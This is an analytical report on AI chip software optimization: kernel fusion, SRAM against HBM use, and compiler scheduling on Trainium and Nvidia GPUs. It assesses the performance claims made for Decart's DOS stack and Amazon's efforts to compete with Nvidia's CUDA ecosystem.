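The chip rereads all the weights for every group of *B* rows, so a larger *B* means less traffic, but the rows also take up SRAM. With a layer from the language model DeepSeek-V3, groups of 128 rows gave 124 operations per byte, well below first-generation Trainium's break-even point of 222, and the calculation took 31.25 milliseconds. Groups of 256 rows were above the break-even point, at 241 operations per byte, but still took 16 milliseconds. Groups of 1,024 rows gave 819 operations per byte and took 10.99 milliseconds, so the break-even point was only a rough guide to the best size. At 4,096 rows the data no longer fitted in SRAM. The chip moved the overflow to HBM and later reloaded 931 megabytes of it, and the time rose to 12.5 milliseconds.

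Some chipmakers avoid HBM and hold the whole model in SRAM. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Groq's first chip at 80 terabytes a second of SRAM bandwidth, 16 times Trainium3's HBM bandwidth, but only 230 megabytes of capacity. The 49-gigabyte model would need more than 200 of these chips for its weights alone. Cerebras offers 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which is still slightly too little. *SHIP*, by Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues, proposes pipelines that serve large language models from SRAM to avoid the limits of HBM bandwidth. Amazon's planned Trainium3SR addresses the same problem.

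### Lower-precision numbers

When memory is the bottleneck, fetching 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones could nearly double the speed, but the gain is often smaller in practice. Jaber and Jaber tested single-user text generation with 8-bit weights against Nvidia's standard 16-bit routines. Their version was up to 1.33 times faster on Nvidia's L4 GPU but at most 1.08 times faster on the A10G. It was also a megakernel, so the lower precision may not account for the whole difference.

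When arithmetic is the bottleneck, the gain from a smaller number format depends on whether the chip has faster circuits for it. By AWS's figures, Trainium3 is almost four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. Four-bit weights can still help with text generation. Patel and colleagues explained that the software can store weights in 4 bits and convert them to 8 on the chip just before the multiplication, so twice as many weights arrive from memory every second.

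Accuracy limits how few bits a model can use. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the 4-bit format Trainium3 supports gives each group of 32 numbers a shared scale factor. This factor must be a power of two, which often fits the group badly and causes rounding errors. Nvidia's 4-bit format uses groups of 16 and allows more finely spaced scale factors. Patel and colleagues concluded that models need more careful preparation to run well in 4 bits on Trainium3 than on Nvidia's chips.

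### Overlapping communication with computation

A large model needs several chips. Amazon says its biggest Trainium3 server has 144. One common way to use them is to give each chip a slice of every layer's weights. Each chip then computes a partial result, and the chips must exchange and add these results before the next layer can start. Their arithmetic units may be idle during the exchange.

Ordinary software starts the exchange only when the whole multiplication finishes, but each part of the exchange needs just one part of the result. Cheng and colleagues sent each part as soon as it was ready. On four H100s running a small language model, this made each step 1.1 times faster. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), by Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind the Llama megakernel, describes a megakernel that runs across several GPUs. Special threads send results in the background while the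 other threads continue calculating.

On GPUs, communication between chips uses processors that could otherwise do arithmetic, so engineers have to balance the two. Trainium3 has separate cores for communication, which Patel and colleagues considered an excellent feature because the two kinds of work don't compete. But software can hide the time spent on communication only if the chip has other work ready to run, and a small model split over many chips may not have enough.

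### Compiler scheduling

A compiler also decides the order in which the chip does its tasks, which core does each one and when to start fetching the data. These choices affect how long the work takes without changing the result. Cohere compared three orders for the same tasks in its megakernel. With one user, its preferred order produced 291 tokens a second. An order that mixed the two main branches of each layer differently produced 282, and one that finished attention first produced 236. Cohere could not fully explain the differences, because moving one task changes when others become ready and how they share the memory.

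Chatterjee and colleagues found that speeding up one part of a model can slow down the whole. In one of the speech models, they gave the part that generates sound codes 88 blocks of threads instead of 80, and it ran 2.2% faster on its own. But the extra eight blocks came from a decoder sharing the GPU, and the two together took 30% longer. Their planning software uses measurements of the separate parts to estimate how they will perform together. It ranked 81 possible layouts for that model and picked the fastest of those the engineers had built. It was also right in all the other cases they tested, 13 in total, though all of these ran on the same type of GPU.

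A compiler can use only information available before the program runs. Ma and colleagues compiled their video models on Trainium2 for fixed input sizes, so they had to pad shorter prompts to the maximum length. They avoided compiling a new program for every length by passing the number of real text tokens to the kernel when it ran. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to optimize in advance because the choice of weights depends on the text itself.

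This is one reason hand-written kernels keep an advantage. When Trainium3 came out in December 2025, AWS claimed a training MFU of 43% for ordinary models with its compiler and about 60% with kernels written by hand in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), its language for programming the chip directly. For mixture-of-experts models, it claimed 20 to 30% with the compiler and more than 40% with hand-written kernels. Patel and colleagues, who reported these figures, expected the compiler to catch up over time but thought hand-written kernels would stay ahead on the newest types of model.

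### Designing the model to suit the chip

All the methods so far, apart from lower precision, leave the model's output essentially unchanged. Engineers can gain more by also changing the model.

Some of the changes are simple. Trainium's matrix unit is a 128-by-128 grid, so a layer 130 numbers wide needs two passes along that side and wastes nearly half of the space. A width of 128 or 256 avoids this. The number of attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation, must also be divisible by four to split attention evenly across four cores.

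In most language models, each layer does attention first and then passes the result to a second block of calculations. In Cohere's North Mini Code, both use the same input, and the layer adds their results at the end. Processors that finish their share of the attention early can start on the other block right away. Cohere wrote that its model therefore gains more from a megakernel than most other models do.

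Changing a finished model is riskier. Song and colleagues replaced each large table of weights in certain layers with the product of two smaller tables, an approximation that needs less arithmetic. In their kernel tests, this made the calculation 1.54 times faster, before any gain from fusion. They then retrained the models briefly to recover the lost accuracy and described the remaining loss as negligible. But even the mildest compression of Llama-3.2-1B, which removed 5% of the weights, lowered its average score on reasoning tests from 43% to 41%, while making the complete model 1.19 times faster. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 9.75 to 14.32.

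For video, Ma and colleagues used a shortcut that needs no retraining. Successive noise-removal steps often produce similar outputs, so their software can skip a step and estimate its output from earlier ones. It first has to calculate whether the output is likely to change much. When they ran this calculation on the server's ordinary processor for the video model Wan, generation took 11% longer than with no skipping. They then moved the calculation to a small program that runs on Trainium and returns a single number at each step.

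## What the Decart Optimization Stack does and how well its claims are supported

Decart uses several of these methods in DOS but has published much less about them than academic groups and rival companies have. It describes DOS mainly in its May 2026 funding announcement, on a sales page and in a post about one of its video models. Decart's list of publications up to November 2026 includes research on video editing and memory in world models, but no technical paper on DOS.

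In the announcement, Decart said DOS includes hardware-aware model design, kernel tooling, proprietary compilers and inference optimization. Decart's sales page, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, adds the runtime, the software that starts kernels and manages memory while a model runs. Decart says DOS fits into a customer's existing systems instead of replacing them.

The sales page describes DOS as "tuning the kernels, compilers and runtime to the hardware". That could mean adjusting the chipmakers' compilers or supplying new ones, so it doesn't answer Deutscher's question. On Trainium, Decart probably builds on at least some of Amazon's software, because Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs said in the announcement that Decart's engineers had "embraced our newest software libraries".

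According to SiliconANGLE, developers can take months to tune a model for a new chip, and Decart says DOS shortens this to a few weeks. If the work still takes weeks, engineers presumably do part of it by hand for each model.

### How Decart built Lucy 2

Decart describes the process most fully for Lucy 2, a model from January 2026 that alters live video in full HD at 30 frames a second. According to *Introducing Lucy 2*, the engineers began with microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure how long the chip takes to perform one operation. They used the results to predict, down to the clock cycle, how long different calculations would take, and then designed the neural network to suit the chip.

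They also combined operations into megakernels and wrote their own software to carry video from the user's camera to the accelerator and back. The software uses WebRTC, a standard for live video on the internet, and queues as few frames as possible.

The published account doesn't give the model's size, its number format, how many noise-removal steps it takes or how many chips serve one viewer. It also doesn't show how much speed each change added. An outside engineer therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from better kernels and how much from designing a model that needs less work. A customer with a finished language model can use better kernels right away, but would have to retrain the model to benefit from a new design.

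Besides kernel fusion, Lucy 2.5 uses self-anchoring, according to Contrary Research. A few seconds into a stream, the model saves one of its own frames as a reference for later edits. This keeps the picture stable but doesn't explain the speed.

Other megakernel developers have been more open. Hazy Research, for example, released the code for its multi-GPU megakernel with *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (2025), so anyone with the hardware can test it.

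### The claimed figures

The table lists the main performance claims in the May announcement and on the sales page.

| Claim | Model | Chip | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,600 tokens a second for AI agents | Not named | Not named | An "industry average" of around 200 |
| 1,500 tokens a second | gpt-oss-120b | Not named | Nothing |
| Full-HD video at up to 100 frames a second | Not named | Not named | Nothing |
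| Live AI 8 times faster | Not named | "Equivalent hardware" | "Any comparable system" |
| 8 times as many tokens a second | Not named | Google TPU | An unnamed baseline |
| 30 times as many frames a second | Not named | Trainium | An unnamed baseline |
| More than 100 times better cost efficiency | Not named | Not named | Nothing |

Two of the claims use a factor of eight but make different comparisons, and the figures in the third, 1,600 and 200, also differ by a factor of eight. All three claims may come from the same result, but being eight times faster than an average is much easier than being eight times faster than every comparable system.

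Decart doesn't give the number format or the number of simultaneous users for any of these figures. It also gives no accuracy results, which would show whether a faster version of a model produces worse answers. Decart's *Model catalog*, which covers its language-model service, promises "bit-identical" output when a request moves between types of hardware. That would be hard to achieve because different chips often add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

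### Text generation

The day after the announcement, Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Decart* that DOS 2.0 could generate "more than 1,000 tokens per second", rather than the announced figure of over 1,600. Chowdhry's other performance figures match the announcement, so Decart probably sent out two versions of its press material. Decart also advertises "over 1,000 tps" for Cogito, its service for renting language models. The 1,600 may be a best result and the 1,000 a speed Decart is willing to offer customers.

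Speeds like these are physically plausible for some models. The model named on the sales page, gpt-oss-120b, is a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI with 120 billion weights. The model uses about 5 billion of them for each token, according to Decart's *GPT-OSS 120B*. At 4 bits each, those take up 2.5 gigabytes, and Trainium3's memory bandwidth would allow about 1,960 tokens a second for one user. Kimi K2.6, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses about 32 billion weights per token, which lowers the limit to about 306 tokens a second per chip. A buyer therefore learns very little from a speed quoted without the model's name.

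Engineers can exceed these limits by spreading the model over several chips or by using speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model reads its weights only once per group. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, reached 1,120 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with this method. The large model accepted almost ten tokens per check on average. Decart hasn't said whether its own figures depend on speculative decoding.

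The number of users matters as much as the model, because "tokens per second" can mean the speed one user sees or the total for all users. The 1.5 million tokens a second that Nvidia advertised for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was the total for a rack of 72 GPUs. In tests for SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, a single B200 produced a total of 44,489 tokens a second when each user received 50 a second. Decart's 1,600 is almost certainly the speed for one user, because it would be a very poor total.

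Decart's sales page has a chart of speed per user against total output on an Nvidia GPU, with DOS ahead of the "market average" at every speed. This would be the most useful evidence Decart has published, but the chart doesn't identify the model, the type of GPU or the companies in the average.

### Comparison with other services

The "industry average" of about 200 tokens a second was too high for some models and too low for others. A week before Decart's announcement, the cloud provider CoreWeave (2026) published a chart of speeds for Kimi K2.6, using data from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The 11 providers, which did not include Decart, ranged from 22 to 205 tokens a second and averaged 87, so the 200 baseline overstated competitors' average speed on this model.

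The baseline for Decart's eightfold claim was far too low for gpt-oss-120b. About ten weeks after the model's launch in August 2025, the inference company Baseten reached around 650 tokens a second on Nvidia GPUs, which Artificial Analysis verified, according to Baseten's *How we made the fastest GPT-OSS on NVIDIA GPUs 60% faster*. Cerebras, whose chips keep weights in SRAM, had reported 2,700 at launch, a figure also from Artificial Analysis. Decart's 1,500 is 2.3 times Baseten's earlier result and a little over half of Cerebras's. The sales page also claims responses "up to 3×" faster per user than leading systems, which fits the Baseten comparison much better than the eightfold claim does.

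Competitors kept improving during 2026. Crusoe's *430 tokens per second* reports that speed for two Kimi models and attributes about 40 tokens per second of it to one rewritten kernel. *Cerebras Brings Trillion Parameter Inference to Enterprises with Kimi K2.6* (Wang, 2026), published the day after Decart's announcement, reports that Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras at close to 1,000 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6. Nvidia says its software cut the cost of running the DeepSeek V4 model by up to five times in one month. At that pace, an advantage over the market average could shrink quickly.

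Outsiders can't easily test Decart's fastest speeds. Cogito's model catalog lists every public model, including gpt-oss-120b, at 70 tokens a second. Decart says it has "locked" the speed for the first version of the service while it adjusts how capacity grows with demand, so that figure doesn't measure what DOS can do. Customers have to go through the sales team to get 1,000 tokens a second or more, and the speed comparison on Cogito's home page is a simulation.

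The speedup claimed for Cogito also depends heavily on the baseline. The home page describes the service, which runs at 1,000 tokens a second, as about 5 times as fast as a typical fast one, which it puts at 200. Decart's *Overview* claims 14 times, because it compares the same speed with the roughly 70 tokens a second that the provider Together publishes for models of a different size. Cogito's own standard service also runs at about 70 tokens a second.

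Public evidence for fast text generation on Google's and Amazon's chips is especially thin. Cogito labels its preview of Kimi K2.6 on TPUs "ultra-fast", but the catalog lists it at 70 tokens a second too. The preview accepts only 9,216 tokens of text, compared with 256,000 for the standard version. This short limit makes fast generation easier because it keeps the KV cache small. Decart's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists that model on Trainium at 70 tokens a second, but on another page Decart tells customers to contact sales because the public service has no capacity for the model yet.

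### Video speed

Contrary Research reported that Decart had claimed up to 100 frames a second on Trainium3 in December 2025, before DOS 2.0. The models Decart sells, including Lucy 2.5, run at 30 frames a second, according to *Lucy 2.5* by fal, a company that rents out access to the model. Both figures could be right, because many cameras supply only 30 frames a second, and a system capable of 100 might use its spare speed to serve three viewers. Decart hasn't said whether it does this or how many chips the faster rate requires.

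A high frame rate also doesn't guarantee a short delay. According to the sales page, Lucy edits live video in under 40 milliseconds at up to 100 frames a second. With that delay and frame rate, the system would be processing about four frames at once. Decart says Oasis responds within 200 milliseconds, a delay that a player would notice more easily.

The thirtyfold gain on Trainium probably reflects a slow baseline as much as it does DOS. Bshara put Lucy 2's MFU on Trainium3 above 80%, so a version of the same model running thirty times slower would have had an MFU of only about 3%. A baseline that low suggests that nobody had yet tuned the code for the chip, unless Decart also changed the model in between.

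### The hundredfold saving

The strength of Decart's cost claim varies by source. The announcement promised more than 100 times better cost efficiency, while Decart's home page offers "up to 100× more performance from the chips you already run". Deutscher reported the narrower claim that DOS cuts the cost of some neural networks a hundredfold.

Better use of the chip alone could rarely achieve this. If a model runs at an MFU of 20%, perfect software could make it at most five times faster without reducing the arithmetic. A hundredfold gain would require a starting MFU of 1% or less. MFU can be that low when a model generates text for a single user. In the earlier example, serving 190 users together produced 65 times as much text, but commercial services already group their users.

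Decart's claimed saving on video probably comes partly from a change of model. Contrary Research reported Decart's claim that it had cut the cost of generating video from hundreds or even thousands of dollars an hour to well under 25 cents. It also reported a more modest claim, that Decart's world models run 10 times more efficiently than alternatives. The larger saving could be real if the old cost was for a slow, high-quality video model and the new cost is for one designed to run live. In that case, the saving would show how cheaply Decart can generate video, but not how much DOS would save a customer that keeps its existing model.

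### Who has licensed DOS

Decart says its DOS customers include "the industry's largest hyperscalers", meaning the biggest cloud companies. Contrary Research reported that the contracts are annual or multi-year and that some involve building the software into large cloud providers' GPU fleets. No customer has been publicly named, except possibly Amazon.

The May announcement called Amazon a "strategic customer" and mentioned a commercial agreement with AWS. The agreement's stated purpose was to bring Decart's world models to AWS customers, so Amazon may have been paying for the models or for engineering work on Trainium rather than for a DOS licence. Adobe, Toyota and eBay invested through their venture arms. The announcement's title referred to backers as "both customers and investors", but the announcement did not specify which of them had bought DOS.

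Decart itself is the only confirmed user of DOS, which it uses to run Lucy, Oasis and Cogito. Because no licensees have been named, outsiders cannot ask customers how much DOS saved them or find out how many contracts cover Nvidia and Google chips, which Amazon would have less reason to support.

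## How Decart fitted its video model to Trainium and what Amazon plans next

CTech reported that Decart ran its models only on Nvidia GPUs until the summer of 2025, when an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference and persuaded him to test Trainium. That December, he demonstrated live video on Trainium3 during an AWS re:Invent keynote. His brother Orian explained the engineering in a separate session, the fullest public account of how Decart uses an Amazon chip. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* contains an automatically generated transcript of that session, so individual words may be wrong.

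### A frame every 50 milliseconds

Most video models work offline. The user types a description, waits two or three minutes and gets a ten-second clip. Orian Leitersdorf said Decart first sped up such a model until it could generate ten seconds of video in ten seconds. A model that produces a whole clip at once still doesn't work for live use, because it can't react to something that happens halfway through, so Decart made the model generate one frame at a time.

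Like Oasis, the model starts each frame from noise in a compressed form and removes the noise in several passes, here guided by the camera picture and the user's instruction. Every pass runs the entire diffusion model. Orian spoke of "a few iterations" in each 50 milliseconds but didn't give the number. If there are four, each would have less than 12.5 milliseconds, because compressing and restoring the picture also takes time. At 100 frames a second, each would have less than 2.5 milliseconds.

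The model also uses a KV cache, which stores results from the frames it has already generated. Without it, a tuxedo the model has drawn onto a speaker might change shape from one frame to the next. The chip can't save time by processing a viewer's next ten frames as a batch, because the camera hasn't recorded them yet.

### Large cores and central SRAM

Orian said Trainium suits this work partly because it has a few large cores. Trainium3 has eight, while Nvidia's B200 divides its work among 148 smaller processors. Each Trainium3 core has 32 megabytes of main SRAM. Orian said that accessing HBM had been one of Decart's biggest obstacles to a fast response. On Trainium, Decart could keep the model's intermediate results in SRAM, next to the multiplication units. He said this isn't possible when a chip's SRAM is small and scattered.

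Generating one frame at a time probably makes this much easier. Suppose a frame has 2,000 tokens and the model represents each token with 4,000 two-byte values. Each layer then passes 16 megabytes to the next. Some steps inside a layer might need four times as much, which would still fit in the chip's 256 megabytes. A clip with a hundred times as many tokens would need 1.6 gigabytes, which would have to go to HBM.

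Orian also said that Decart was able to "completely avoid HBM", but this is unlikely to be true of all the data. Under the same assumptions, the KV cache takes up 32 megabytes per layer for each earlier frame, so a 30-layer model would need almost a gigabyte per frame. The weights probably take up several gigabytes more. Unless Decart spreads a small model over many chips, the cache and the weights both have to come from HBM.

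Reading the weights adds little delay, however. With 2,000 tokens in a frame, the chip does about 4,000 operations for each byte of 8-bit weights, far above the break-even point of 514. Removing the traffic from intermediate results therefore helps most, which supports Orian's account of where the speed came from.

His brother, Dean Leitersdorf, seems to contradict it. In Kazuya's other *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcript, of the keynote by Peter DeSantis and Dave Brown, Dean described a megakernel that achieved "maximum HBM memory utilization". He said Decart's models have three parts: a language model that reasons about the scene, a video model that handles the pixels and an encoder that connects them. These parts usually run one after another, but the megakernel runs them all at once on the same chip.

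The two accounts are compatible if the parts use different resources on the chip. A language model generating text spends most of its time reading weights from HBM, which leaves the arithmetic units nearly idle. A video model can keep those units working on data already in SRAM. Running both together would use HBM and the arithmetic units at the same time, though neither brother explained it this way.

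### Communication, kernels and the profiler

Decart also divides the work on a frame among several chips or cores. Besides splitting the weights (tensor parallelism), it gives each chip or core a share of the tokens, including those from earlier frames (context parallelism). Trainium's separate communication cores exchange the data during the calculation, and Orian said this did not slow the calculation down. The results for earlier frames are already in the KV cache, so the chips can send them before a layer needs them.

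This is important for live video because splitting a single frame among more chips is one of the few ways to generate it faster.

Decart wrote the kernels in NKI, which gave its engineers access to the chip's individual instructions, so they could work out the best way to map their model onto the hardware and implement it. Joe Rowell of Poolside, an AI company that also uses Trainium, described a more gradual method in the same session. His team starts with ordinary code that is "maybe 80% of the way there" and uses NKI for roughly the last tenth of the performance. Decart's method takes more expertise but lets engineers change the model itself when the chip handles part of its design badly.

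Orian thought the profiler, a tool that records what each part of the chip is doing at every moment, was one of Trainium's most helpful features. DeSantis said in the keynote that the chip has dedicated circuits for this, so engineers can measure a program in live use without slowing it down. When a frame takes 10 milliseconds, a half-millisecond pause uses up 5% of that time, and the profiler shows which part of the chip was waiting.

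Dean said the move to Trainium took much less time than Decart had expected, and he told CTech that only 26 days passed between Amazon's invitation and the demonstration. Decart prepared 16 backup systems for it, including one for the failure of an entire Amazon server farm. The demonstration showed that the model could run live on Trainium3, but not how many chips it used or how fast it would have run on a GPU.

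### The reported results

Decart and Amazon published several versions of the result at around the same time, in the two talks, Dean's interview with CTech, a statement from Dean on AWS's page of Trainium customers, and Amazon's announcement of the chip.

| Source | Speed on Trainium | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Leitersdorf in the keynote (Kazuya) | "On a path to" 4 times the frame rate | Not given | "State-of-the-art GPUs" |
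| Orian Leitersdorf's session (Kazuya) | Trainium2 twice as fast as GPUs, Trainium3 twice as fast again | Not given | "State-of-the-art GPUs" |
| Customer page (AWS) | Up to 4 times the frame rate; 10 milliseconds instead of 40 | 2 times better cost efficiency | "Top GPUs" |
| Launch announcement (Amazon) | 4 times faster | Half | "GPUs" |
| Interview with Dean (CTech) | Nearly 101 frames a second instead of 26 | "Significantly" lower | A GPU, not named |

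All of these come from Decart, so they don't independently confirm one another. Amazon's announcement is also more definite than Decart's own statements. On the customer page, Dean attributed the gain to "early testing" and qualified it with "up to", and in the keynote he described the fourfold speed as something Decart was still working towards.

The frame rates and delays look like the same measurement in two forms, since each frame takes 38 milliseconds at 26 frames a second and 10 milliseconds at 101. A typical camera delivers 30 frames a second, or one every 33 milliseconds, according to GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026). The GPU version would fall slightly behind such a camera, while the Trainium version would have more than 20 milliseconds to spare on each frame. The viewer's total delay is longer than the processing time because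 the video also has to travel to the data centre and back.

Both brothers also reported a utilization of 80%. Orian called this the MFU, while Dean called it "Tensor Core utilization", which can be higher than the MFU if some of the calculations are unnecessary. It is unclear whether the figure is for training or for live video. Orian mentioned it when discussing moving the models to Trainium3 for training, and Dean mentioned it right after the frame rate. An MFU of 80% would be very high for a complete model. AWS claimed only about 60% for training with hand-written kernels, and the 85% that Song and colleagues reached on first-generation Trainium was for a single pair of multiplications.

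Orian's comparison of the two Trainium generations is easier to check against the hardware. Amazon's largest Trainium3 server has 4.4 times the computing power of its Trainium2 predecessor, but it has 144 chips instead of 64. Each chip is therefore about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, while its memory bandwidth is only about 1.7 times as high. If Orian was comparing single chips, Lucy 2's performance rose about as much as the chip's arithmetic speed, as one would expect if memory no longer limits the model.

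### The claim of half the cost

Amazon announced "4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs." A frame costs about half as much as on GPUs, because the saving already includes the higher speed. The phrase is very unlikely to mean that a frame costs an eighth as much, since Dean said on the customer page that cost efficiency doubled.

At a hypothetical price of $4 an hour, a GPU that produces 26 frames a second generates a thousand frames for 4.3 cents. A Trainium system that produces 101 frames a second would halve that cost, to 2.1 cents, if it were priced at about $7.80 an hour, nearly twice the price of the GPU. At $2 an hour, the Trainium system would generate a thousand frames for about half a cent.

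Amazon sells Trainium as the cheaper alternative to GPUs, so it is odd that the Trainium system would be more expensive per hour. Decart may have used two or more Trainium chips in place of each GPU, which would fit Orian's remarks about dividing the work. Or the two factors may come from different tests, one tuned for speed and the other for cost.

### The unnamed GPU

A fourfold advantage means little without knowing which Nvidia GPU Decart used, because Nvidia's GPUs differ so much in speed. At 80% of its 8-bit peak, a Trainium3 chip does about 2 quadrillion useful operations a second. If one such chip was nearly four times as fast as one GPU on the same model, the GPU did about 0.5 quadrillion. That would be about a quarter of the 8-bit peak of an H100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2023 and 2024, but only about 12% of the peak of the newer B200. A share that low on a B200 would suggest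 that a good engineer could have made the GPU version much faster.

If Decart used two Trainium chips, the GPU must have done twice as much work as in that estimate. An H100 would then have run at about half its peak, which is respectable, but each Trainium chip would have been only twice as fast as the GPU.

Decart is unlikely to have neglected its GPU code, as it had spent two years on Nvidia hardware and earned its first income by tuning GPU code for other companies. But it fitted Lucy 2 closely to Trainium, and a model designed around a large central SRAM may run poorly on a GPU, even if another model with equally good pictures would run well there. Decart and Amazon also both stood to benefit from a favourable comparison when the chip launched. A fairer test would let specialists in each chip design their own model for the same picture quality, but nobody has published one.

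Tuning may have mattered more than the choice of chip. If the thirtyfold gain on Decart's sales page was measured against untuned code for the same model, that code ran at only 3 or 4 frames a second, and Trainium was much slower than the GPU until Decart's engineers worked on it. Amazon would have good reason to pay for such an improvement if the engineers can repeat it on other customers' models.

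### Whether the gains carry over to language models

Most of those other models are language models, and some of Decart's methods suit them only in part. When a language model reads a long prompt, it processes thousands of tokens together, much as a video model does with a frame. Keeping intermediate results in fast SRAM and running communication in the background can both help here. They help much less when the model generates its answer, because the weights and the KV cache normally don't fit in Trainium3's SRAM, and reading them from HBM limits the speed.

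Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that in recent language model tests Trainium3 roughly matched and sometimes beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token, counting the full cost of owning and running the hardware. They credited both the chip's design and Amazon's low supply costs. Trainium's basic unit is a whole block of numbers, whereas Nvidia added circuits for such blocks to a chip originally designed for graphics.

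Trainium3 did even better in a test that imitates coding agents, with up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*. The typical request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, so much of the work may be processing input rather than generating output, though agents often resend the same text and the chip can reuse its earlier results. The figures were a preview and left out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system.

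These tests provide little evidence about the value of DOS. Amazon submitted the coding results on 25 November, two days after it announced the deal and before it owned Decart's technology, so they most likely reflect Amazon's own software. They make Decart's video result more believable, since Trainium3 evidently can compete with good GPUs. But they also mean that DOS now has to improve on code that is already fast.

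Amazon had already made quick progress on language models. In its launch announcement for Trainium3, it reported that each chip handled three times as much text as a Trainium2 chip when running OpenAI's gpt-oss. That gain exceeds both the twofold increase in arithmetic speed and the smaller increase in memory bandwidth, so better software or shorter number formats probably account for part of it.

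### The plans for integration

Globes reported that DOS will go into Trainium and Inferentia, but little else is public about how Amazon will use it. Globes also reported that the three founders have committed to stay at Amazon for five years. Amazon hasn't announced what jobs they will have or who will run the combined work. Annapurna is part of DeSantis's organization, so the founders will probably report to him directly or through Nafea Bshara, who is leading the purchase.

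Decart's engineers could write kernels for the library that Amazon gives its customers, improve the compiler so that customers need fewer hand-written kernels, or tune the largest customers' models one by one. Rowell advised anyone moving a model to Trainium to ask AWS for help, because the chip sometimes requires knowledge that outsiders lack. Decart's team has already fitted a difficult model to Trainium and could provide such help, but only to a limited number of customers, while a better compiler would benefit all of them. Amazon promised in December 2025 to make its compiler and kernel library open source, but it has not said whether it would also release DOS.

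The founders could also influence the hardware, though perhaps not soon. At re:Invent 2026, a week after the deal, Amazon said it would launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). With the launch that close, Amazon has probably settled most of the design, so Decart's engineers would first have to adapt software to Trainium4 and would influence the circuits of later chips.

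Their methods should be more useful on Trainium4, where kernels that keep intermediate results in SRAM would save more time than they do on Trainium3. Amazon now expects Trainium4 to have ten times the computing power of Trainium3 but only five times the memory bandwidth, up from earlier targets of six and four times. To stay busy, its arithmetic units will need about twice as many operations for each byte from memory, roughly 1,000 instead of 514. The tenfold figure is probably for 4-bit numbers, as the earlier sixfold target was.

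Amazon is also moving towards SRAM in its hardware. It designed a language model called Ergo together with Trainium3SR, much as Decart designed Lucy 2 around Trainium3. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, Xie and colleagues wrote, and 智东西 gave its speed as 2,200 tokens a second. Unless the chip checks several guessed tokens at once, generating text for a single user at that speed would require about 60 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth even with 4-bit weights, as much as the HBM of 12 Trainium3 chips provides. Trainium3SR could extend Decart's approach to the part of a language model's work that now depends most on HBM.

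Amazon will still run many Nvidia chips. AWS chief executive Matt Garman said at the conference that the company would add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). DOS already works on Nvidia hardware, so Amazon could also use it to get more out of the GPUs it rents to customers. That would save money sooner than moving those customers to Trainium, but it would also make Nvidia's chips more attractive. Amazon has not said whether it will keep developing the Nvidia version.

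## Nvidia's software advantage and Amazon's attempts to reduce it

In recent tests, Amazon's Trainium3 chip matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token. But a company that already uses Nvidia chips has to pay to switch before it saves anything. Nvidia spent years building its CUDA software, and Fortune (2025) counted that work among Nvidia's biggest advantages. Over the past year, Amazon has tried to make switching cheaper, partly by buying Decart's technology.

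### What it costs to leave Nvidia

A startup that wants to move its speech recognition model from Nvidia GPUs to Trainium must first get the model to run on the new chip. Its engineers probably wrote the model in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that 85% of AI researchers and developers use, according to *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026). When a PyTorch program multiplies two tables of numbers on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch passes the job to a ready-made kernel, often from one of the CUDA libraries. cuBLAS has kernels for multiplication, cuDNN has kernels for other common neural network operations, and NCCL moves data between GPUs. Another chip needs its own version of every operation the model uses, and one missing operation can stop the program.

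A program that runs may still be slow. Nvidia and outside developers have already tuned CUDA kernels for most of the popular types of model, so the startup gets reasonable speed on a GPU without writing its own. On Trainium, it may have to do much of the tuning itself. The speech software company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2, but only after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

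Faults are also easier to fix on Nvidia chips. If the speech model starts producing nonsense, the cause could be in the startup's code, PyTorch, the compiler or the chip. CUDA has so many users that someone has often already had the same error and posted a solution. On a less common chip, the engineers may have to wait for the manufacturer to help.

Hiring costs take the longest to reduce because many engineers have used CUDA at university or in an earlier job, but few have written kernels for Trainium. The startup can train its own staff or compete for a small number of specialists.

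These costs depend only loosely on how many chips a company uses, so they are hardest for small customers to recover. Suppose the move takes five engineers six months and costs $1 million, and Trainium then cuts the computing bill by 30%. A company that spends $500,000 a year on GPUs would need almost seven years to recover the money, while one that spends $50 million a year would need less than a month.

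Trainium's best-known customers are mostly very large. *亚马逊收购Decart DOS优化栈，自研芯片软件生态补位战提速* (陆, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Uber among the customers of Amazon's chip business. In July slides for Neuron users, AWS (2026) added Pinterest, which plans to train and run models on Trainium as part of a $4 billion commitment through 2031. Decart was much smaller but had its own kernel specialists.

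### Why outside developers matter

Writing for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in December 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that competitors are held back more by "the millions of external developers" who contribute to software for CUDA than by Nvidia's own engineers.

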